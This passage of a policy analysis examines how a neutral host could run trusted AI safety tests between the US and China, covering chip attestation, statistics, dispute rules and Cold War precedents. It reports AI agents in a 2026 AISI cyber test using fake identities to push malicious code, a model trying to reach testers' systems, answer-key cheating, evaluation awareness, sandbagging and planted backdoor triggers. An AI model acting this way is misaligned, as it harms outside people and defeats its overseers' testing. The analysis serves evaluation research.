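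Stealing a key could do more harm than stealing a file, because an attacker could use the key to make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one. A developer that trusted the attestation would then send its weights straight to the attacker. The chips' designers don't promise to stop every such attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the company's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its connections.

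This weakness is especially serious for a host. A cloud customer can reasonably hope that strangers won't get into the data centre. At a neutral test site, the host's staff would have access to the machine, and they are among the people the encryption is supposed to keep out. The site would therefore need strict physical security. Both sides could inspect the machine before the session, seal it, watch it together throughout and see its drives destroyed afterwards. Encryption would then be a second layer of protection. Both governments would have good reason to avoid a site that relied on attestation alone.

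### Whose chips?

The whole procedure depends on trusting the chip makers. Intel and AMD make the main processors in the two pilots and sign the certificates used to verify them, and Nvidia makes the AI chips. All three companies are American. Some of the processors' lowest-level software is secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it, and Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

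Beijing has already shown that it distrusts Nvidia. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A regulator that suspects a remote switch in a chip is unlikely to accept the chip maker's signature as proof that a Chinese model is safe from copying. The usual assurance about enclaves, that the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to collude, is also weaker if both are American, because the US government could try to compel both.

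Huawei offers a Chinese alternative. It documents confidential virtual machines for its new Kunpeng 950 processor and has a white paper on security for its Ascend AI chips. A host may be able to buy the equipment, since Huawei showed its largest Ascend systems outside China for the first time in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. Epoch AI lists 128 gigabytes of memory for one version of the Ascend 950, which is less than a B200 has but enough for a large model spread across several chips. But switching to Huawei would only reverse the problem, because American developers are unlikely to load unreleased weights onto Huawei hardware.

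A host could instead keep both kinds of machine and run each country's models on that country's chips. This would do much to protect the weights, since neither developer would have to trust the rival's manufacturer. It would do less to make the results credible, because Washington would be relying on a Huawei signature as evidence that the Chinese model had taken the test, and Beijing on an Nvidia signature for the American one. The arrangement would also expose the host's questions to both manufacturers.

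Running every model on both kinds of machine makes the results more trustworthy but the weights more likely to leak. Suppose each kind has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. If the host accepts a result only when the two machines agree, both would have to be compromised for a false result to pass, and the chance of that is 1%. But a leak from either machine would expose the weights, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%.

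As a compromise, the host could run the same open-weight model on both machines and check that the scores matched, allowing for small differences in how the chips round numbers. It would then run each secret model only on hardware its developer accepted. A compromised machine could still run the public model correctly and give false results for the secret one, so the check would help but could not rule out tampering.

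An air gap also reduces how much either side has to trust the chips. A hidden transmitter or remote switch would be of little use in a shielded room with no network, and destroying the equipment afterwards would prevent anyone from recovering data from it. These measures protect the weights and the questions even if the chip maker is dishonest. They can't confirm that the chip computed the answers correctly, but falsifying a long test convincingly would be much harder than copying a file. Physical isolation may therefore be more useful to rivals than better cryptographic signatures.

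### Keeping the model contained

The host must also stop the model from harming anyone outside the test. Britain's AISI failed to do this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

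In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It wanted them to be able to download tools and show their full abilities, and it had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had made that choice with earlier models and didn't reconsider it soon enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct.

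The activity took place between July 25 and 28. General security monitoring detected it on the last day, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the test with tools designed to catch such behaviour in real time.

Other testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, and later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. Reviewing transcripts after a test is useful, but it doesn't replace limiting what a model can access.

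Enclaves would not have prevented the British incident. Trask and colleagues suggest that attestation might one day help to contain advanced models, because a model that altered its weights or its test environment would no longer match the approved fingerprint, and the machine would stop. The agents in the British test used a connection that the testers had given them, so they didn't need to alter anything, and the fingerprint would still have matched even though the approved set-up was unsafe.

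Double-blind testing could make containment harder. Someone has to watch a dangerous test as it runs, but the developer isn't allowed to see the questions, and the tester may be allowed to see only limited outputs. The host could put an automatic monitor inside the enclave, running code that both sides had approved and able to halt the test. The host would also want a person in the room who could cut the power without asking either government.

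AISI's own changes are a sensible starting point for a host. It now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. It also checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route and assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. A host should also keep the runs separate. In the British test, one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In a comparison between countries, an American model could leave messages that help or mislead a Chinese one.

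The political damage from a failure could also be greater. Britain had to notify GitHub, where the agent had acted, and work with two American companies that already trusted it. If an American model under test in Singapore attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might not believe it was an accident. Singapore would have to explain what happened without revealing the test questions or the model's secrets. The American and Chinese governments should therefore agree before the first session on what the host may disclose in an emergency.

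## What would make both sides accept a result?

Both governments would need to believe that the right model took the test, that nobody stole anything, and that the test measured what it was supposed to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists much the same difficulties for countries that want to evaluate each other's models. It warns that measurement may remain a problem even if engineers solve the other two, because the science of evaluation is still young. Sealed machines and fingerprints can show that a particular file answered a particular set of questions, but not that the questions were fair or that the model's answers reflected its full ability.

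### Agreeing on the questions

A test's result depends heavily on which questions are chosen. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with contributors from CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei, acknowledges that one model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and risk categories. Estimates of China's lag illustrate this. Britain's AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, while CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind across a wider range of subjects.

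The two sides could agree on subjects, formats and difficulty without showing the developers any questions. Each government could submit sealed tasks, and the host could add its own. After the developers had handed in the fingerprints of their models, a public random draw would pick the final tasks.

A government might still submit tasks that its own companies' models had practised. The host could check for this by scoring models separately on the tasks from each source. If an American model scored 15 points higher on the American tasks than on the host's, and a Chinese model scored the same on both, the host would have reason to examine the American tasks more closely.

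### Fixing the plan in advance

Before the first run, the host should give both sides a written plan stating the number of runs, token limit, scoring rules, threshold and statistical method. Otherwise a tester can make many comparisons and report only the convenient ones. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons between two equally good models has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, guards against this by running every pairwise comparison and requiring stronger evidence for each one as the number of comparisons grows.

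A side could secretly run the test first and then propose the plan that suited it. Drawing the tasks late makes that harder. A plan can also be too rigid, because some tasks turn out to be broken. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. Scoring that task as a failure would not have measured the model's hacking skill. The plan should therefore list the faults that justify dropping a task, and people who haven't seen the scores should decide whether one has occurred.

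### Treating the models equally

Giving both models identical prompts can favour one of them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones, and found that prompts chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. They chose prompts for each model separately, trying them out on a fifth of the transcripts.

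A host could put equal effort into each model, with the same number of staff days, practice tasks and tokens, instead of giving both the same prompts. It should also let each developer propose its own set-up. Developers will propose a good one in a contest of ability, but in a test for dangerous abilities they want a low score, so they have a reason to propose a poor one. The host should therefore try its own set-ups on the practice tasks too, and run the real test with whichever set-up worked best.

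Safeguards raise a similar difficulty. During AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 was running without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes those safeguards as standard on the company's general-release models, so a developer could reasonably say that such a test didn't examine its product. The World Internet Conference suggests separating a model's underlying harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, which would mean testing every model with and without safeguards. The test without safeguards matters more for open-weight models, so this rule would probably affect Chinese developers most.

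Both models should also take every task in English and Chinese. Some tasks should be written first in English and others in Chinese, so that translation errors don't all hurt the same side. People should check the automatic scores in both languages. The plan must say how to combine the results from the two languages. If a model refuses to help with an attack in English but agrees in Chinese, an average would hide the difference, so a danger test should report the worse result.

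A host that runs 200 tasks in two languages still has only 200 independent tasks, so translation doesn't double the evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a mathematics benchmark of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 separate questions made the results look almost twice as precise as they were.

### Observers and repeat tests

Observers from both countries could watch the random draw, the set-up and the scoring. They should record any objection before they see the scores, because an objection raised only after a bad result is much less convincing. An observer could memorise questions and pass them to a developer at home, so most observers should watch the procedure without seeing the questions.

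Each side also needs to send technical experts, because diplomats can't judge whether a token limit, for example, was reasonable. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the 2024 talks in Geneva failed partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

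Either side should be able to demand that a test be repeated, preferably by a different team, much as chemical weapons inspectors send samples to more than one laboratory. But a developer could easily abuse repeats by keeping only its best result. If a model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, three tries raise its chance of passing at least once to 49%. The host should therefore pool all the runs instead of letting a new result replace an old one, but keep runs on a changed model separate.

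### When is a gap between two scores real?

Suppose CAISI and a Chinese laboratory test the same model's hacking ability, using separate but comparable sets of 200 tasks each. The Chinese team reports a success rate of 42%, and CAISI reports 50%. Each might suspect the other of bias.

The standard error of the difference measures how far apart luck alone would typically push the two scores:

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.05, or 5 points.

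Dividing the 8-point gap by its unrounded standard error gives *z* ≈ 1.6. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time, so chance could explain the gap. But this doesn't prove the teams' methods were equally good. With 200 tasks each, a true gap of 8 points would be significant at the usual 5% level only about 36% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 610 tasks per team, and detecting a true gap of 4 points that often would take about 2,400 per team.

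Comparing the two teams' methods takes fewer tasks if both teams use the same ones. With separate sets, one team may simply have drawn harder tasks. With a shared set, the difficulty is the same for both, and the comparison depends on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose both teams record a success on 67 of the 200 tasks and a failure on 83, while CAISI alone records a success on 33 and the Chinese team alone on 17. The scores are still 50% and 42%. But if the two methods were equally good, each of the 50 disputed tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur only about 3% of the time. The same two scores now suggest a real difference between the methods. With this much agreement between the teams, about 300 shared tasks would be as informative as 610 separate ones.

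A real difference wouldn't show that anyone had cheated, as Singapore's and South Korea's conflicting rankings show.

Repeated runs matter because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller's example compares two models on 198 questions. The smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Further repeats help less, because the models also differ in which questions they tend to get right, and repeats don't reduce that variation.

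Repeated runs matter even more when misconduct is rare. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who did only one run would miss the behaviour 79% of the time, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can undermine all these calculations. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at Britain's AISI, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would have ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models they examined, the newest did best.

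That experiment asked the models directly, so it measured what they can recognise when prompted. Models also recognise tests without prompting, often without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's work on reading a model's internal activity. That work found signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

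The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar Anthropic experiment, in which reducing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested in some cases made it more likely to misbehave when tempted. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found this year that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that the effect varies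 in size and direction from one model to another. A host therefore can't apply a standard correction to every score.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a related worry. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI's findings, reports that models could sandbag when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. AISI has also tested ten ways to detect it. But a government could accept that models don't sandbag on their own and still suspect that a rival developer had trained one to do so, perhaps with a hidden trigger.

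Even friendly testers can disagree about how to explain a reassuring result. When investigators examined the July incident, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested. Beijing or Washington could cite that disagreement to reject a good result for the other country's model.

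### Why danger is harder to dismiss than safety

If a model writes a working attack in a test, the host can give both sides the record, and each can check that the attack works. If the model fails, they have nothing similar to check, and a suspicious government can attribute the failure to weak elicitation or sandbagging.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same distinction with a worked example. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the agreed limit is 10%, so it appears to pass. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, well over the limit. They also prove that an average across test-like and realistic settings can't reveal such a gap, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

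A host should therefore report the two settings separately. For a model already in use, the host could build realistic tasks from records of real work, if the developer would share them. An unreleased model has few such records, so this check would be weakest for the models that most need an outside test.

A finding that a model is dangerous can still be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, so some of its correct answers didn't come from the research skill the benchmark was meant to measure. A developer could also argue that its model misbehaved only because it thought the setting was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also found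 that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the setting is simulated.

### What the host should report, and to whom

The host could report in several forms, and each suits different people.

| Form of result | Who gains | Who might refuse |
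|---|---|---|
| Public score | Buyers, other governments and the developer that does better | The developer that does worse, and its government |
| Confidential report to both governments | Security agencies, which get enough detail to act | Developers, because a rival government would learn their models' weaknesses |
| Yes-or-no finding against a threshold | Governments that need a decision but want to reveal little | A developer whose model is near the line, or a government that rejects the threshold |
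| Agreement on method alone | Both governments, at little risk, and developers, who hand over nothing | Officials who want evidence about actual models |

Publishing scores would tell the rest of the world the most, but it would also turn a safety test into a competition. If a model's weights were public, a high hacking score could even attract criminals to it.

A confidential report could describe how the model failed, which would help the developer fix it. The rival government could use the same details to attack or misuse the model before the fix was ready. The full details could go to the developer first, and both governments could receive the same shorter version on the same day.

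A yes-or-no finding reveals the least, but it can make a small difference look decisive. In the example above, with a threshold of 45%, the model would pass on the Chinese team's score and fail on CAISI's. But the 95% interval around each score extends about 7 points either way, so both intervals include the threshold. The host should be able to answer "inconclusive" and run more tasks.

Agreement on method looks the most achievable. Singer recommends that the two countries start by discussing how to test for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams. Singer would not have them explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. The World Internet Conference similarly proposes exchanging methods and running joint evaluations first, then gradually exploring whether to recognise each other's results.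 Neither proposal is a government's position, but it is encouraging that an analyst at an American think tank and a Chinese-led group would both start with methods. Methods can also build some trust when each side tests separately. Singer notes that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the results of Shanghai AI Lab's own evaluations as similar to his company's.

Whatever the form, the publication rules should be set before the results are known. If either government can block publication, the public will see only results that embarrass neither, and will reasonably discount them. The host could instead set a publication date and allow each side to remove only certain kinds of detail, such as test questions, working attacks and trade secrets. It should disclose that a test took place even if one side withdraws, so that withdrawing doesn't make a bad result disappear. The World Internet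 Conference also wants evaluators to state their uncertainties and conflicts of interest. For Singapore, those conflicts would include any investment it hoped to attract from the developer.

### Settling a dispute

There is no public record of a dispute procedure for AI tests between rival governments. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China and Singapore, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. A host would have to design its own procedure.

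1. **Preserve the evidence.** The host seals the logs, answers, fingerprints and machines. Nobody publishes a score while the dispute is open, except under the time limit in step 6.

2. **State the objection.** The objecting side has 14 days to say in writing what went wrong, such as a faulty task, a bad translation or too low a token limit. It must also say what evidence would change its mind.

3. **Check the records.** A panel of three examines the objection. Each side names one member, and both choose the third from a list that they agreed before the test. If the objection concerns scoring, people who don't know which model gave which answer mark the answers again.

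4. **Rerun only what is in doubt.** If the records don't settle the matter, two teams run the same fresh tasks. The panel calculates beforehand how many tasks and repeats they need. The new runs join the old ones, unless the panel has found a fault that makes the old ones invalid.

5. **Give reasons.** The panel confirms the result, corrects it or declares it unresolved. Members who disagree can add their own explanation.

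6. **Keep to a deadline.** After 60 days, say, the host publishes what it has, marked as disputed.

The deadline matters because a developer could otherwise release its model while the argument continued. If there is a credible sign of danger, the host should send the developer the details at once, without waiting for the deadline. Both governments should agree beforehand what precautions apply in the meantime.

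This procedure could settle arguments about broken tasks, scoring and chance. It would be less likely to settle a claim that the model hid its abilities, because a model that hid them once could hide them again in the rerun. Access to the weights would help, since testers could retrain the model and see whether its score jumped. Without that access, the panel might have to declare the matter unresolved.

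## How did neutral hosts fare when rival powers relied on them before?

Rival governments have relied on neutral ground and outside laboratories before, though not to test AI models. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened in Austria in 1972 for scientists from both Cold War blocs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends samples to laboratories around the world and asks its member states to accept the results. Spying allegations hurt IIASA badly and the OPCW much less, and both still operate.

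### An institute for both blocs

IIASA began as an American idea. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, a former White House adviser, to explore setting up an institute with the Soviet bloc to study problems that all industrial economies shared, such as pollution and traffic. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of Premier Alexei Kosygin. The talks took six years, and scientific organisations from 12 countries founded the institute in London in October 1972. The fullest account is McDonald's *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998). McDonald worked at the institute and relied mainly on American documents, so the account may be kinder to IIASA and to Washington than a Soviet one would be.

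The negotiators made the institute formally non-governmental. Its members were bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, although governments supplied most of the money. The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third of a $3 million budget, and the other members would split the rest equally. The National Science Foundation, a government agency, paid the American share. Moscow wanted to include East Germany, which Western governments did not recognise. Because the members were not states, an East German academy could join without those governments having to recognise the country.

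Austria's neutrality was only part of the reason it won the institute. Soviet negotiators liked Vienna because it was neutral, close and cheap, and had few strikes. The Americans preferred London or Paris because they doubted that good Western researchers would move to Vienna, and in 1969 the two sides agreed orally on Britain. By late 1971 only Austria and France were still competing. France offered a site at Fontainebleau, then withdrew it as renovation estimates rose. To match Austria's tax and customs privileges, France would also have needed a formal agreement between governments, which neither the United States nor West Germany would sign alongside East Germany. Austria offered money, the privileges and, according to the Austrian Embassy in Washington's *Global Solutions for Global Problems*, a former Habsburg summer palace at Laxenburg. A divided working group voted for Laxenburg in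 September 1972. A country that wants to host AI tests may find that a building, a budget and convenient legal terms matter as much as a reputation for neutrality.

The two powers also divided control. The council's chairman was Soviet and the director American, and the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto. This reassured both governments but slowed daily work. At first, every cheque signed by the founding director, Howard Raiffa of Harvard, needed a second signature from a Soviet deputy who was often in Moscow. Raiffa got round this with a discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation. An AI test site would have to act faster than that if a model under test started attacking outside computers.

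Research at the institute covered energy, farming, water, population and air pollution. One early success was a study of the spruce budworm, an insect that damages North American forests. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, met there in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together before they left. The founders ruled out strategic subjects from the start. In 1974 the council even refused to hold a summer exercise on subjects such as the economics of deep-sea mining, because governments were negotiating over the law of the sea.

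The institute did no confidential research, partly so that spies would have nothing to find. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked the office door. Some members wanted to approve publications in advance, but settled for a disclaimer that each paper gave its authors' own views.

### How the institute lost Washington and survived

IIASA came under suspicion despite its openness. In 1981 a British magazine reported that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official who ran the institute's external relations, was involved in espionage about North Sea oil. Belozerov denied it but resigned at once and went home, saying that even an allegation could harm the institute.

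In October 1981 the director of the National Science Foundation cited a tight budget and other priorities as the Reagan administration's reasons for cutting the American contribution to IIASA (*U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA*, 1981). The foundation also complained of poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity, according to McDonald. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next year's budget, this time adding national security to its reasons. Congress disputed the other reasons but left the judgement on security to the president, though it said it was unclear whether anyone had fully evaluated the evidence. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay in IIASA.

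Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, appealed unsuccessfully to Ronald Reagan for American support for the institute. In his reply of March 20, 1982, in the Reagan Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis*, Reagan cited the budget, the "recent espionage case" and Soviet-backed repression in Poland. He also complained that the Soviet bloc had used the institute to gain more access to Western scientists, techniques and data banks than Washington would normally have approved in a direct exchange.

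That last complaint could easily recur with AI. A government that limits what its rival can get directly will worry that the rival might get it through a third country. American officials still had this worry in 1986, when a letter drafted at the State Department summarised an intelligence assessment of the institute. The assessment warned that Soviet scientists might gain access to supercomputers, and that the institute's rules made it impossible to keep them out.

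Outsiders can't judge how much spying took place. According to McDonald, some people say the classified record fully justifies the American withdrawal, and others call it an embarrassment to American intelligence. Austria could do little either way, because it was not the accused and had no say over the evidence.

IIASA survived because its members were not governments. When the National Academy of Sciences withdrew, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took over the membership on January 1, 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, or 57% of its dues, and went on raising private money for about a decade, according to the American Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. The Soviet government had decided to leave, but Gvishiani won over a superior, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. The Soviet member kept paying its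 full 1982 contribution of $1.92 million. Britain's Royal Society left, and nobody found the money to replace it.

Money was short in the years without regular American funding. From 1984 the US government would consider paying for individual projects after a security review. The White House rejected the first large proposal after almost a year and a half, and later ones took 14 or 15 months each. Regular support returned only after 1989, as the Cold War was ending and President George H. W. Bush wanted research on climate change.

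IIASA is good evidence that scientists from rival powers can work together in a third country for many years, even through a political crisis. It is much weaker evidence about testing secret models, since the institute avoided secrets altogether. Private donors kept the institute going by replacing a government's dues, but they could not supply a developer's unreleased model or a government's permission to send it abroad.

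### How the chemical weapons laboratories work

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states. Its inspectors need analyses of suspicious samples that an accused government can't easily dismiss, but they don't look for neutral laboratories to provide them. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. The United States, Russia and China have two each, and Singapore and Switzerland have one each.

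1. A laboratory gets its quality controls accredited and enters the OPCW's proficiency tests. For each test, one laboratory adds chemicals related to the treaty to materials such as soil or water, and the others try to identify them. A separate laboratory evaluates the answers.

2. To qualify, a laboratory must have taken at least three of the last five tests, and must have scored three A's, or two A's and a B, in its three most recent. It normally has to take at least one test a year. After a failure the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status, and stops sending it real samples. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026.

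3. In a real case, the OPCW chooses several laboratories and does not publish their names. Each receives three containers with nothing to show which is which, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. One holds the real sample, one a blank and one a control.

4. The blank is similar material without the suspect chemical. If a chemical turns up at much the same level in the blank and the sample, it probably came from the soil, the solvent or the laboratory's own equipment. The control contains a substance that the OPCW has put there on purpose, so a laboratory that fails to report it has missed something.

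5. The laboratories work separately and report to the OPCW, which writes its own report for member states. It does not pass on the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal who wrote them. In proficiency tests the precautions go further: OPCW (1998) told participants to delete the names of laboratories and analysts, and to write only in English.

The proficiency tests used to be easier than real cases, because the organisers labelled the sample and the blank and sent no control. By 2026 each participant received two sets of sample, blank and control, according to conference slides by Atas.

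Agreement between laboratories is strong evidence here because there are so many possible compounds that two laboratories working separately are very unlikely to name the same wrong one. Both could still be misled if someone had contaminated the sample before the OPCW divided it. The programme therefore also tests laboratories on chain of custody, the record of who has handled a sample, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

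### The Spiez case

On March 4, 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At Britain's request, the OPCW collected samples and sent them to four designated laboratories. According to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a specialist's commentary, two laboratories examined samples connected with the three people in hospital and the other two examined samples from the surroundings. On April 12, the OPCW announced that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

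Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named one of the four as the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute. He said Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and its precursors, and that the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals but Russia had not. He also asked why the OPCW had left this out of its report, according to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* (2018). Citing a Swiss laboratory was shrewd because few listeners would suspect Switzerland of favouring Moscow.

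Spiez could not correct the story. Its spokesman told the Russian state news agency TASS that the laboratory's contract required it to keep its work confidential (*Swiss Spiez Laboratory ‘bound to OPCW for confidentiality’, says spokesperson*), so it could not even confirm that it had taken part.

The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on April 18 in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He said that a precursor of BZ known as 3Q had been in the control sample, which the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two laboratories found and reported it, as they were supposed to, and the OPCW recorded this in its report to member states. The chemical had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, in which the laboratories had identified only the nerve agent.

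On this account, Lavrov had presented a successful quality check as evidence of a cover-up. The explanation fits the OPCW's normal procedure, and member states heard a detailed technical briefing, but the public had to trust the organisation about what the control sample contained. Britain's ambassador called Lavrov's remarks a breach of the treaty, according to CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*.

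The Dutch government later disclosed an attempt to spy on the OPCW as well. On April 13, the day before Lavrov's speech, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their hired car contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. A laptop showed online research into the Spiez Laboratory, and the men had train tickets to Switzerland for April 17, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*.

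The American indictment *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, filed in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, alleges that the Russian GRU officers planned to target Spiez next. No court has tested the claim, and the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* states that the charges are only accusations. Russia rejected the whole story. It summoned the Swiss and Dutch ambassadors in September 2018 over what it called "unsubstantiated accusations", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Summons Swiss and Dutch Envoys Over Spying Allegations* (2018).

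Lavrov said that Moscow had received confidential information from Spiez, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. The four men never made their trip to Switzerland, so that trip can't explain how he learned of the laboratory's findings.

The designated laboratory system survived the dispute. In March 2026 Spiez was still designated, as were both Russian laboratories, which had earned an A in every test they had taken since 2023. Russia attacked one result but stayed in the system that produced it, probably in part because the system was backed by a treaty and included Russia's own laboratories. A new host for AI tests would start with neither advantage, and one serious dispute might end the arrangement.

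The host countries' intelligence services also mattered. The Dutch stopped the operation, and Swiss intelligence confirmed working with them and the British, according to Swissinfo's *Russian agents ‘tried to spy on Swiss chemicals lab’*. A building holding unreleased American and Chinese models would be at least as tempting a target as a chemical laboratory, so its host would need to protect it equally well.

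### How far the chemical method fits AI models

A chemical sample is stable, and the OPCW can divide it among several laboratories. A model is even easier to share in one respect, because every copy of the weights is identical and a cryptographic fingerprint can prove it. But anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the whole model, whereas a stolen vial of contaminated soil is of little use. Sending a secret model to four laboratories would therefore create four places to steal it from. It would be safer to bring several teams, one after another, to the same guarded machine, although they would then all have to trust that machine.

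Chemical test results also stay relevant for longer than AI test results. What was in the soil at Salisbury in March 2018 will not change, but a developer may replace a model a few weeks after its test. Unlike a nerve agent, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, four separate teams could all wrongly conclude that it is safe.

The laboratories were asked to identify a chemical, whereas AI testers usually measure how often a model succeeds or misbehaves. Singapore and South Korea ranked the same three models differently on the same tasks, so if an AI proficiency test asked for a score, it would be hard even to decide which score was correct.

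A test with planted faults would avoid that problem. A host could take an open-weight model, train one copy to help with cyberattacks whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, and leave another copy unchanged. CAISI, a Chinese laboratory and the host's own staff would each receive both copies under code names and try to find the fault. Nobody would have to reveal a secret model, and both governments would learn how good the testers were before trusting them with one.

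The host would need many such controls. A team that found the fault in all ten models could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to about a quarter of such faults. Showing that the miss rate was below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

Code names would work less well for AI models than for soil samples. A soil sample gives few clues about which government would like which result, but testers who know Claude or Kimi might recognise either model from its style within a few answers. The host could hide the names and obvious clues from the people who score the answers, but it probably couldn't hide a model's identity from the people who run the tests.

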